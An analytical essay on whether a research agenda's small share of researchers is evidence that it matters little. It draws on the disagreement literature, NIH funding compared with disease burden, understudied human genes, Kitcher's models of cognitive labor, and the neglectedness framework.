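Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly, who are on opposite sides of the debate about disagreement, both agree with Goldman on this. Elga calls it "completely uncontroversial" that an additional opinion counts only so far as it is independent, and Kelly wrote in 2010 that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Barnett quotes both in *Belief Dependence*, then turns to Jennifer Lackey, who disputed the principle in 2013.

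Lackey's argument is easiest to follow in Barnett's example of a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite, and Chad copies Beth. Lackey would say that the value of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement gives an outsider more reason to trust her answer, even though he got it from her. If he copied blindly, his answer adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to Chad's irrational way of forming beliefs and so sees no need for a special principle about dependence.

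Checking can add a lot of evidence. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad checks her answers and catches half of her mistakes. If he agrees with her, the chance that her answer is right rises from 83% to 91%. If he had instead solved the problem separately and was as good as she is, his agreement would raise it to 96%.

Barnett accepts that checking adds weight but defends the principle with another case. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an outsider should consider the two equally likely. The millions are all rational and none of them copied anyone, but they have only applied one method many times. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if an outsider could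 have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known.

His account is consistent with most of what Lackey noticed, since nobody can be certain in advance that a careful checker will agree. It also applies closely to the bridges. If 1,980 researchers all consult ultrasound records and find no deep corrosion, they are like the people who watch the strut, and their agreement is about as much evidence as one competent reading of the records. A researcher who tested ultrasound against cut concrete before relying on it would add further evidence.

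### Working on something else is not a verdict

Everyone in the examples so far has considered the question, but a headcount of a field also includes people who never have. A researcher may study ultrasound because her supervisor did, because a laboratory near her family was hiring, or because she enjoys signal processing, and she may never have heard of the hidden-corrosion agenda.

If a researcher has not assessed the agenda and would be doing the same work whether or not it mattered, her job is no evidence about whether it matters. The likelihood ratio is 1, and it is still 1 for a thousand such jobs taken together.

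An outsider would learn more from knowing what share of the researchers who assessed the agenda went on to join it. If only 40 of the 2,000 bridge researchers have ever looked into hidden corrosion, the 20 who work on it are half of that group. If 1,000 have looked into it, the 20 are only 2%.

The first case makes the agenda look better than it may deserve, since people often look into a subject because they are already inclined to believe in it. Gregory Lewis, writing about trust in experts, gives the example of philosophers of religion. Most of them believe in God, while most philosophers do not, and he suspects that belief draws people into the specialty.

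Even well-informed people may not choose to work on what they think matters most. Someone who thinks hidden corrosion is the field's biggest gap may stay with ultrasound because she is good at it and needs the income. Conversely, Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, defends working on a theory one thinks is probably wrong, because a field benefits when some of its members explore unlikely ideas. The twenty corrosion researchers therefore do not necessarily all think their topic is important. Surveys, such as those of AI researchers, measure opinion more directly, though many respondents may not have studied the question.

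### Whether to defer anyway

An engineer might accept all this and still doubt that her view of hidden corrosion is better than the field's. Lewis argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally able person, and that they should adopt the expert consensus in nearly all cases.

Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. In his example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges and have told each other everything they noticed. Oliver, who knows only this, should say 60%, and over thousands of such trees he would make smaller errors than if he always sided with Adam or always with Beatrice. Adam also knows that he and Beatrice are equally reliable, so Lewis thinks he should move to 60% as well. Adam's feeling that Beatrice has missed something doesn't justify staying at 80%, because she feels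 the same about him.

Lewis answers the common objection that experts are biased by asking, "How are you better?" An amateur may share the bias and will usually know less. Bad incentives also seldom make experts less reliable than guesswork. A drug company wants favourable results whether or not its drug works, but such results are easier to get if the drug works.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, took the other side in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). His strongest argument is that a community can leave a valuable project undone without anyone being stupid. He imagines a field where researchers take up any project that offers at least two citations per day of work, and funders pay for whatever brings them enough prestige. A project that would save many lives cheaply, but brings few citations and little prestige, may then attract nobody. An altruistic researcher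 could take it up only if some funder also cared mainly about saving lives. The lack of researchers on such a project is evidence that it brings few citations or little prestige, not that it would save few lives.

This challenges premise 3, that researchers who notice an important agenda will work on it. Supporters of a small agenda need evidence for this obstacle, as they would for any other supposed obstacle. For hidden corrosion, they would have to show that work on it brings fewer citations or grants than other work of similar quality. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, that a sloppy thinker will "detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it". Even people with a reputation for being correct contrarians seem to Lewis to be wrong more often than right, though they beat chance.

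Yudkowsky also objects that modesty makes people ignore what they know about themselves. If everyone who believes they reason well must assume they are only as reliable as the average person who believes this, then training in statistics or a good record of predictions makes no difference. By the same rule, he argues, a person who is awake should put the chance that they are asleep at about a third, because people who dream often think they are awake. The comparison works well against a rule that ignores all differences between people, but less well against Lewis, who gives more weight to people with better records or more knowledge and only denies that a person's own opinion deserves extra weight for being their own.

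Lewis has more trouble applying modesty to itself. He admits that most epistemologists reject views as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently reject them too. He responds by exempting the question of how modest to be, and concedes that this exemption is inelegant. According to Justin (2025), philosophers have so heavily criticised the general idea of moving towards the views of equally able people who disagree that one has already written its obituary. *More hope for conciliationism*, Justin's paper, defends the idea.

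Deference also distorts the evidence that later people rely on. Suppose Adam's estimate is 80%, and Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% out of respect for him but reports only the new figure. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, averages the three and gets 60%. The original estimates average 53%, and Charlie's result is higher because it counts part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis recommends that people keep two figures, their own reading of the evidence and their view after considering everyone else's, and that they usually publish the first.

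A researcher can report two estimates but usually has only one job, so a headcount can't record both. If most people in a field choose their topics after deferring to the majority, the headcount reflects their deference, and an outsider who defers to the headcount repeats Charlie's mistake on a larger scale. Lewis also warns that if everyone in a field defers, nobody will find out when the experts are wrong.

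Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree less about small agendas than it first appears. Lewis accepts that expertise can be patchy. Public health experts, for instance, know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine on its own. He also considers someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful are coming. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He suggests, among other things, finding out whether members of either group changed their minds after talking to the other.

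The engineer could likewise look for ultrasound researchers who have examined the corroded samples, and ask whether they still trust their records.

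## How closely research effort follows importance where both can be measured

Testing whether research effort follows importance requires a measure of importance that does not depend on how much attention researchers pay to a subject. Medicine can use the illness and death that each disease causes. Genetics has a rougher measure, from surveys and experiments that cover nearly every human gene. Comparing these measures with numbers of papers and amounts of funding shows that effort follows importance loosely, and follows earlier effort much more closely.

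### Research money and the burden of disease

The usual measure of a disease's burden is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. When someone dies early, each year between their death and their life expectancy counts as one DALY. Each year that someone lives with a disability counts as a fraction of a DALY, set by a standard weight for the disability's severity. A person who lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.3, and then dies twenty years early, accounts for 3 + 20 = 23 DALYs.

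In 1999, Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe compared the burden of 29 common conditions in 1994 with what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on each in 1996. Neither the number of people with a condition nor the number of new cases predicted its funding. Deaths predicted it weakly, and disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) predicted it best. In *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (2011), Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues repeated the comparison with burden in 2004 and funding in 2006. They calculated that DALYs explained 39% of the variation in funding in the first study and 33% in their own. On average, a condition with twice the burden of another received only 37% more money.

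The amount spent per DALY varied enormously. The last column below divides their funding figures by their burden figures, which are for North America.

| Condition | NIH funding, 2006 ($ million) | DALYs, 2004 (thousands) | Dollars per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 150 | 10 | 15,000 |
| AIDS | 2,902 | 583 | 4,980 |
| Breast cancer | 718 | 684 | 1,050 |
| Peptic ulcer | 17 | 40 | 425 |
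| Lung cancer | 266 | 1,384 | 192 |
| Depression | 335 | 4,564 | 73 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 67 | 1,647 | 41 |

Peptic ulcer received 0.1% of the money spent on the 29 conditions, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which makes breathing difficult, received 0.6%. Inferring from these small shares that both conditions were minor would be about right for peptic ulcer but wrong for COPD, which caused the loss of roughly forty times as many years of healthy life as peptic ulcer did.

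Some of the gaps have good explanations. Tuberculosis and AIDS are infectious, and they do far more damage in poorer countries than in the United States. A disease may also have a low burden today because earlier research on it succeeded. But when Gillum and colleagues used worldwide burden or projections for 2015 and 2030 instead, the match with funding was no better.

Gross, Anderson and Powe later returned to the question with Jeromie Ballreich in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (2021), which studied 46 diseases in 2008 and 2019. Disease burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variation in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 explained 88%. Once they accounted for 2008 funding, burden no longer had a statistically significant effect.

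Changes in funding were almost unrelated to changes in burden. The correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For example, drug use disorders grew from 3.5% to 5.5% of the country's total burden, an increase of 58%, but funding for research on them grew by only 25% after inflation.

Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, found an even weaker relationship for 27 diseases between 1994 and 2019. DALYs explained about 13% of the variation in funding in an average year, and almost none when the analysis included HIV/AIDS. Much of the difference from the other two studies probably comes from the method. Carter and Gevorkian compared plain percentages, so one disease with very high funding and a low burden can dominate the result. The other two teams used logarithms, which reduce the influence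 of such extremes.

Carter and Gevorkian also noticed that the relationship weakened from 2016, when the US government greatly increased funding for Alzheimer's research although the disease's relative burden had not changed. Some researchers then mentioned Alzheimer's in grant applications that had little to do with it, so part of the growth in its share may be relabelling.

How much research a disease gets also depends on where its patients live. Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, compared the papers published on 134 diseases from 2010 to 2014 with each disease's worldwide burden in 2010. Diseases that weigh most heavily on rich countries, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's, made up 13% of the burden and 34% of the papers. Diseases found almost entirely in poorer countries, such as malaria, made up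 14% of the burden and 4% of the papers. The first group had about ten times as many papers per DALY as the second.

Research in the poorest countries roughly followed the local disease burden. Almost 70% of their papers dealt with diseases that weigh more heavily on poorer countries, which caused more than 70% of that burden. But these countries produced 0.6% of the world's papers, while high-income countries, with 10% of the global burden, produced nearly 80%. Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014), in *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, likewise suggest that attention to local disease is a primary influence on health research. A disease's share of the world's papers is therefore better evidence of how much it matters in countries with many researchers than of how much it matters to humanity.

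### Genes and proteins that few people study

Around 2000, the Human Genome Project gave biologists their first nearly complete list of human genes, and so of the proteins those genes encode. They could now choose among thousands of proteins that nobody had studied, but they mostly kept working on the ones they already knew.

In *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011) counted papers on the 518 human protein kinases, a family of enzymes that includes many drug targets. Fifty kinases, about 10% of the family, accounted for 84% of the papers published up to 2002, when a catalogue of the whole family appeared. The same fifty still accounted for 77% of papers from 2003 to 2008 and 74% in 2009. The 300 least-studied kinases, well over half the family, received 5% of the papers in 2009. Aled Edwards and five colleagues also reported this concentration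 of research in a shorter companion article in *Nature* in 2011.

A team that blocked kinases in human cells had already found that most of the kinases the cells needed remained relatively unexplored, so importance does not seem to justify this concentration on the fifty popular ones.

*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) looked for a similar mismatch across the whole genome. It used two signs of importance that do not depend on a gene's popularity. If very few people carry a broken copy of a gene, the body probably needs it. A gene may also matter if scans of many people's genomes have linked it to a disease or another trait. The most-studied genes were about three to five times more likely to show these signs, so attention is some evidence of importance. However, they received 13 times as much attention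 as the least-studied genes.

These two ratios are not strictly comparable, since an important gene might deserve far more than five times the work of an unimportant one. Other results in the same study are harder to explain if researchers choose genes for their importance. Genes already in the literature by 1991 made up 16% of all genes but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, and 27% of genes had never been the main subject of a paper.

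Modern experiments can test most human genes at once, so little-studied genes do turn up in the results. A follow-up study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024), traced what happens to them next by comparing the genes flagged in each experiment with those named in the title or abstract of the resulting paper.

| Type of experiment | Studies | Genes flagged | Genes named in a title or abstract |
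|---|---|---|---|
| Which genes change their activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 |
| Which proteins bind to each other | 296 | 7,919 | 311 |
| What happens when a gene is disabled | 15 | 9,268 | 18 |
| Which genes vary with a trait or disease | 450 | 1,043 | 413 |

In the studies of gene activity, the flagged genes had previously been studied about as much as human genes in general, but the named ones had been studied much more. Later papers citing these experiments also concentrated on well-studied genes. Richardson and colleagues conclude that biologists abandon little-studied genes between finishing an experiment and reporting its results.

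The first row of the table exaggerates the loss. An abstract has room for only a few gene names, and the 148 studies flagged 18,295 genes at least once. That is most of the roughly 20,000 human genes that encode proteins, so being flagged at least once is hardly a sign of importance. Better evidence comes from a more selective list of genes, which an NIH initiative identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's drugs. Of those genes, 44% had never appeared in the title or abstract of any paper on the disease.

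### Why a share stays small

These studies suggest several causes of a small share, and some have much less to do with importance than others.

The availability of research tools is one of the best-documented influences on what gets studied. Isserlin and colleagues examined the 48 human nuclear receptors, proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules. Biologists discovered about thirty of them at around the same time in the 1990s, when nobody knew what they did and all of them looked like possible drug targets. Companies tried to make chemical probes, molecules that switch one particular receptor on or off, for the whole family, but succeeded for only some receptors. By 2009, all of the 19 most-studied receptors had a high-quality probe that any laboratory could obtain, compared with only 2 of the other 29.

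Papers on a receptor also tended to increase after its probe came out, which suggests that the tools attracted the research. Isserlin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate causation from correlation, and existing research can also lead laboratories to make new tools. Richardson and colleagues found that biologists were more likely to highlight a gene if a public catalogue offered a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in experiments) for it. They suspect that this is partly because laboratories make such materials for the genes they already study.

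In *Q&A*, a 2011 interview with Akst for The Scientist, Edwards said that scientists usually justify a project by the importance of the protein. He called this argument circular for a protein that nobody has studied. A laboratory needs a new tool to find out whether the protein matters, but has to show that it matters before anyone will fund the tool.

Biologists are also much more likely to study a human gene if they have already studied its relatives in other species. Stoeger and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how many papers each gene had, using 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as the gene's length and how active it is in various tissues. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, and it rose to 0.87 when they added the number of papers on related genes in species such as mice and flies.

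*COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found in 2020 that biologists studying the new disease were ignoring human genes that genome-wide data had linked to it, unless those genes were already well studied for other reasons. The authors warned that they could not yet tell how important each gene was, and that follow-up work might still be under way.

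Institutions also preserve old priorities. The economist Frank Lichtenberg found that older NIH institutes and centres tend to have larger budgets, with a correlation of 0.64 between age and budget. Ballreich and colleagues suggest that people who have spent years building expertise in a disease have reason to argue for continued funding.

Studying an unknown protein is also a career risk because it takes longer, and students have theses to finish and young professors have a few years to earn tenure. Isserlin and colleagues add that grant applicants must explain how their work fits with existing knowledge and show preliminary results, and that reviewers often dismiss proposals on unstudied proteins as a "fishing expedition". Stoeger and colleagues report that even the NIH grants meant for exploratory or innovative work closely reproduced the usual imbalance between genes.

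Biologists who study human genes may no longer need to fear that work on less-studied genes will be ignored. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on these genes have tended to collect more citations than papers on popular ones. But this finding covers only projects that ended in a paper, and a young scientist may worry more about having nothing to publish. Researchers in middle-income countries do appear to face a citation penalty. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that when these researchers worked without foreign co-authors, they earned fewer citations for work on diseases of poorer countries than for work on diseases of rich countries.

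In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied reviewers in a real grant competition at a US medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system. The school's own researchers, 142 in all, each scored 15 randomly assigned, anonymised proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. A librarian assigned standard keywords to every proposal, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the proportion of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

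In an analysis of the 689 scores with full data on the applicants, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, a gap about as large as the standard deviation of all the scores (2.6 points). A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty.

Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random. They controlled for each proposal's topic and length and for the applicant's publication record, but could not rule out that reviewers were right to score very novel proposals lower, since such ideas may have worse prospects on average. They did find evidence against a more cynical explanation, that reviewers favour their own specialty. Reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose expertise was furthest from it. An agenda with few specialists may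 therefore get higher scores from outsiders than it would from its own experts, but if its ideas are very new, the penalty for novelty may outweigh that advantage.

Funders have interests of their own. Adding the income of charities devoted to each disease to Gillum and colleagues' model raised the share of variation it explained from 33% to 41%. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that 23 large drug companies concentrated on largely the same kinds of disease as researchers in general, although public money could have paid for research that the market neglects. They think companies influence public research partly by paying for some of the work in public laboratories.

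Some subjects are harder to study. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026) reports that little-studied genes tend to have appeared more recently in evolution and to be active at lower levels and in fewer tissues. This makes them harder to investigate with standard methods, which often rely on related genes in laboratory animals. Evolution has also preserved these genes less strictly, as one would expect if some of them matter less, so it is hard to tell how much of the neglect is due to difficulty and how much to lower importance.

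These causes don't keep every share small. Biologists had hardly studied the kinases BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2 in 2002, but they gave them far more attention by 2009, after geneticists linked them to cancer or Parkinson's disease. Researchers can respond within a few years to clear evidence that a topic in their field is important, much as premise 3 of the argument from small share predicts.

### Whether a mismatch is a mistake

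A funder can have good reasons to spend little on a terrible disease, because the chance of progress matters as well as the burden. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues do not expect research to be in proportion to burden. They give the example of complications in childbirth. Doctors already have solutions for some of these, but the solutions do not reach everyone who needs them, and more biomedical research would not change that. Gillum and colleagues suggest that funders may also see less need for new treatments where prevention already works, as with measures against smoking. That might explain some of the low spending on lung cancer and COPD.

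Part of the mismatch may be measurement error. About 55% of NIH spending goes to basic science, and much of it is hard to assign to any one disease. Work on how cells divide might eventually help cancer patients without being counted as spending on any cancer. Such errors make the link between funding and burden look weaker than it is.

Ballreich and colleagues doubt that scientific opportunity explains the rest. If it did, funding should shift as discoveries create new opportunities in some diseases and work on others stalls. They find it hard to believe that the relative chances of a breakthrough stayed the same for 11 years, or for the 23 years over which they found a similar pattern in the original 29 conditions. Their point is strong, but stable funding can be sensible. A laboratory that has studied diabetes for twenty years has trained staff and equipment, and may achieve more with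 another million dollars than a newcomer to COPD would.

The gene data also help test whether difficulty explains neglect. Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that pointed to possible experiments for 83% of the genes that had never had a full paper. They conclude that the obstacles that delayed the discovery of these genes no longer prevent their study. Many neglected genes are therefore open to research, but they may still be harder to study than the popular ones, because a possible experiment can be slow or expensive.

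Funders may be right to spend little on COPD if research on it has poor prospects, but its small share would then reflect that difficulty rather than a small burden. The more tractability explains an agenda's share, the less we can infer from that share about the agenda's strategic importance.

### How much weight a small share deserves

The NIH figures for 2006 make it possible to calculate a likelihood ratio from real data. Suppose that the ten conditions with the heaviest burden count as important and the other 19 do not. Two of the ten, lung cancer and COPD, received less than the median amount of funding, and so did 12 of the 19. A small share was therefore about three times as likely for an unimportant condition as for an important one:

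(12 ÷ 19) ÷ (2 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.2

With this ratio, learning that something has a small share would lower the chance that it is important from 10% to 3.4%. That is a substantial change, but the ratio depends on the cutoffs chosen and is based on only 29 conditions. If one more important condition had fallen below the median in place of an unimportant one, the ratio would have been about 1.9.

Most research agendas probably deserve a lower ratio than this. Doctors and statisticians count the victims of common diseases, patients campaign for research, and Congress has pressed the NIH to consider burden. Almost everyone can see that depression is a serious problem. Nobody keeps comparable records for an unsolved problem within a specialty, such as hidden corrosion.

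A share should count for even less as evidence of importance when we know that habit explains it. Ballreich and colleagues found no clear effect of disease burden on 2019 funding after controlling for 2008 funding. Someone who knew a disease's 2008 funding would therefore learn little about its burden from its 2019 funding. With only 46 diseases, the analysis could have missed a modest effect of burden, but the 2019 figure mostly reflects an earlier decision and is clearly far from an independent judgement.

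Where researchers lack tools, a small share of research may not be evidence that a topic matters little. Of the 48 nuclear receptors, 27 had no freely available, high-quality probe, and none of those 27 was among the 19 most studied. If the chemistry of a receptor is the only reason it lacks a probe, then an important receptor without one was about as likely to be neglected as an unimportant one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A small share would be much stronger evidence that a receptor matters little if a good probe for it had been available for years.

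## Why an important agenda may need only a small share

Premise 3 of the argument from small share is that researchers who notice an important agenda will work on it, so its share will grow. But even a well-run field might give such an agenda only a few researchers, because an agenda can be important without needing many people.

Economists drew a similar distinction to explain why diamonds cost far more than water, even though people need water to live and can do without diamonds. Adam Smith discussed this puzzle in *The Wealth of Nations*, and later economists solved it by separating total value from marginal value, the value of one more unit. All the water in the world is worth an enormous amount, but most people have plenty, so another glass adds little. Another diamond adds more because diamonds are scarce, and prices follow marginal value.

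The economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk imagined a farmer with five sacks of grain. The farmer needs the first to survive and the second to stay strong. He feeds the third to his animals, makes whisky from the fourth and gives the fifth to the pigeons. If he loses a sack, he stops feeding the pigeons rather than eating a fifth less. So one sack is worth only as much to him as feeding the pigeons, even though he would starve without any grain.

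A research agenda's total value is what the field would lose if nobody worked on it, and its marginal value is what one more researcher would add. A field gets the most from its people when moving one of them from any agenda to another would gain nothing. An agenda that the whole field depends on may reach that point with very few people.

### A safety check that needs 2% of the effort

Suppose a field's output depends on its main work and on a safety check, as bridge inspection depends on someone testing whether the inspections can be trusted:

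output = C^0.98 × S^0.02

C is the share of the field's researchers who do the main work, S is the share who work on the check, and the two add up to 1. If nobody works on the check, S is zero and so is the output. Yet output is highest when only 2% of the researchers work on the check.

A little more effort on the main work raises output at a rate of 0.98 × output ÷ C, where C is the main work's share of effort. The rate for the check is 0.02 × output ÷ S, where S is the check's share. The rates are equal when C is 98% and S is 2%, so the field can't gain by moving anyone from that split. If the check's actual share is 0.2%, its rate is 10 times output, while the main work's is about 0.98 times output, so one more researcher adds about ten times as much on the check as on the main work.

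The check is the best place for the next researcher, so its 0.2% share doesn't mean that it hardly matters. Even if every researcher fully understood the check's importance, its share would rise only to 2%.

The formula has a weakness, though. It gives zero output without any checking, but a tiny amount of checking avoids most of the loss. Cutting the share for checking from 2% to 0.2% reduces the field's output by only about 3%, because the main work can largely make up for the missing checks. If instead every 49 researchers on the main work needed one person to check their results, and unchecked work were worthless, the best share for checking would still be 2%, but cutting it to 0.2% would do far more damage.

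| Share of effort on the check | Output under the formula, compared with the best possible | Output if every 49 researchers need one checker |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 50% |
| 0.2% | 97% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 92% | 0.5% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

An agenda's ideal share therefore does not settle its strategic importance. That depends on how well other work can replace it.

The same problem arises with industries. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. Under Hulten's theorem, the same small loss of efficiency in either would reduce the country's output equally, because in an efficient economy the effect of a small change depends only on an industry's sales. But a large loss of electricity would do much more harm than a similar loss at Walmart, because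 other industries can't easily replace electricity. Baqaee and Farhi show that sales alone are enough to predict the effect of large changes only in special cases, including formulas like the one above.

Oil sales were worth about 2% of world GDP in 1972 and almost 8% in 1980, after several cuts in supply. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains that the same cut in supply would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. Buyers who could not do without oil paid more for it, so its growing share of spending showed how much they needed it. A shortage of safety checks in a research field may have no such effect, because people won't offer higher pay for checks they don't know are missing.

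### Dividing researchers between rival approaches

A small agenda may provide something the rest of the field needs, such as a safety check. It may instead be an alternative way to reach a goal that most of the field shares, and there can be good reasons to keep a few people on it even if everyone agrees it is less promising.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography gives the better chance, so they all choose it. But only building models can reveal the structure, so the chemists "are still working on the problem".

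Kitcher treats a method's chance of success as a function of the number of people who use it. In one version, with n people, the chance is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra people bring it towards that limit. For simplicity, he assumes that at most one of the methods can work. If both methods have the same k, the best number of people for the more promising one, in a community of N, is

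N/2 + ln(p₁ ÷ p₂) ÷ 2k

or everyone, if the formula gives more than N.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, crystallography has a p of 60% and model-building a p of 20%, and k is 0.05 for both. If everyone uses crystallography, they have a 60% chance of finding the structure. If 39 of them build models instead, the chance rises to 74%.

A 39% share is not small, and the formula gives an even more equal split in a larger community. With 1,000 chemists, 489 should build models, because the later recruits to crystallography add almost nothing. But if k were only 0.01, all of the original 100 should use crystallography, because each of them would still add a useful amount.

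A small minority makes most sense when the less promising method needs few people. Kitcher allows methods to respond to effort at different speeds, represented by k. If model-building had a k of 0.5 in the community of 100, the best number of model-builders would be 11. The chance of success would be 79%, and the 11 model-builders would contribute about a quarter of that.

These 11 chemists can agree with the other 89 about which method is better. Like Lewis, Kitcher thinks a person can usefully pursue a theory without believing it. His example of a useful minority is Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the phlogiston theory of combustion when only a handful of chemists still took it seriously. Priestley was probably unreasonable to persist for so long, but Kitcher thinks it was not bad for chemistry that a few people gave the theory every chance to succeed.

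### What competition for credit does to the shares

Nobody assigns scientists to methods in this way, so Kitcher asked whether selfish scientists might divide themselves sensibly. He supposed that they all want a prize for finding the structure, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A crowded method is then less attractive, because more people would compete for the prize if it worked.

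In the example with 100 chemists and a k of 0.05 for both methods, prize-seekers would settle with 85 on crystallography and 15 on model-building. Their chance of success would be 70%, which is higher than the 60% if everyone chose the more promising method but lower than the best possible 74%. If model-building had a k of 0.5, 25 chemists would choose it, although 11 would be enough.

If two methods both respond quickly to effort, researchers seeking a prize divide roughly in proportion to the methods' chances of success. In that case, an agenda with a 1% share would have about a hundredth of the total chance of success. Its small share would be good evidence of poor prospects, but it might still be worth having a few researchers work on it.

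Michael Strevens developed this idea into an explanation of science's priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to the first person to make it and little or none to anyone who makes it later. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he treats the rule as a way to distribute researchers among programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. He argues that it works especially well where a second success adds little to the first, as is typical in science. Weisberg (2010) writes in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* that scientists who want credit must consider both a project's chance of success and their own chance of finishing first. The second consideration draws some of them to less crowded projects.

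Both accounts assume that scientists know how many people work on each project. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tested this assumption with a simulation of 500 scientists choosing between two projects. The projects had equal rewards and the same maximum chance of success, but one was harder and needed more people to reach that maximum. Each scientist was rewarded in proportion to how much they raised their project's chance of success.

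When the scientists could see everyone's choices, most worked on the harder project, which was the best arrangement for a community of that size. Muldoon and Weisberg then limited how many colleagues each scientist could see. When the scientists could see only about a third of their colleagues, most chose the easier project, and when they could see fewer than about an eighth, nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who can see only a few of the people on the easier project will overestimate how much it needs another person.

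Competition for credit can fail in other ways. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, examines how the priority rule might fall short of its potential. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the rule systematically discourages scientists from repeating other people's experiments, since those who confirm a result are not the first to find it. Safety checks that usually confirm what everyone already believes could be discouraged in the same way. For example, the hidden-corrosion researchers might get little credit for years of cutting into bridges that turned out to be sound.

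### When a small share is a reason to join

People who look for neglected problems assume that extra effort has diminishing returns, meaning that each new researcher adds less than the one before. They often use a framework that multiplies a problem's importance, its tractability and its neglectedness. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, an article by 80,000 Hours, credits the grantmaker Open Philanthropy with creating it. 80,000 Hours uses the words "scale" and "solvability" for importance and tractability. The three factors are:

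- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

The good that one extra person does is the product of an agenda's importance, tractability and neglectedness. One more person increases the staff of the hidden-corrosion agenda by 5%, from 20 to 21, but increases the other 1,980 bridge researchers by 0.05%. Hidden corrosion is therefore 99 times as neglected as the rest of the field. If the two were equally important and equally tractable, the extra person would do 99 times as much good working on hidden corrosion.

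Differences in neglectedness can be very large. 80,000 Hours compared the roughly $300 billion spent each year on global health with the less than $100 million spent on fighting factory farming, and called factory farming over 1,000 times more neglected. On its scales, problems vary by a factor of a million in neglectedness and by a factor of 10,000 in tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies even less among the problems people usually analyse, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If so, neglectedness can easily affect a problem's ranking more than tractability does.

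These comparisons rely on logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources solves about the same fraction of a problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar rule by considering problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Suppose a problem is equally likely to need 10 to 100 years of a researcher's work, 100 to 1,000 years, or 1,000 to 10,000 years. Increasing the work from 10 years to 100 then adds as much to the chance of success as increasing it from 100 to 1,000, although the second increase takes ten times as much additional work. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers how to extend this reasoning from single problems to whole fields.

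### Combining neglectedness with the evidence from share

The argument from small share is compatible with the argument from neglectedness. If researchers tend to choose important agendas, a small headcount is evidence that an agenda is less important, but it also means that one more person would make more progress. The marginal value of working on the agenda depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose expected importance grows as the square root of headcount. An agenda with a hundredth as many people as another then has a tenth of its expected importance. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, one more person would solve a hundred times as much of its problem. The smaller agenda therefore has ten times the marginal value:

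1/10 × 100 = 10

More generally, if expected importance grows as headcount to the power a, marginal value changes as headcount to the power a − 1.

| Value of a | Expected importance with a hundredth of the people | Marginal value with a hundredth of the people |
|---|---|---|
| 0: headcount says nothing about importance | the same | 100 times as much |
| 0.5: square root | a tenth | 10 times as much |
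| 1: importance in proportion to headcount | a hundredth | the same |
| 1.5 | a thousandth | a tenth |

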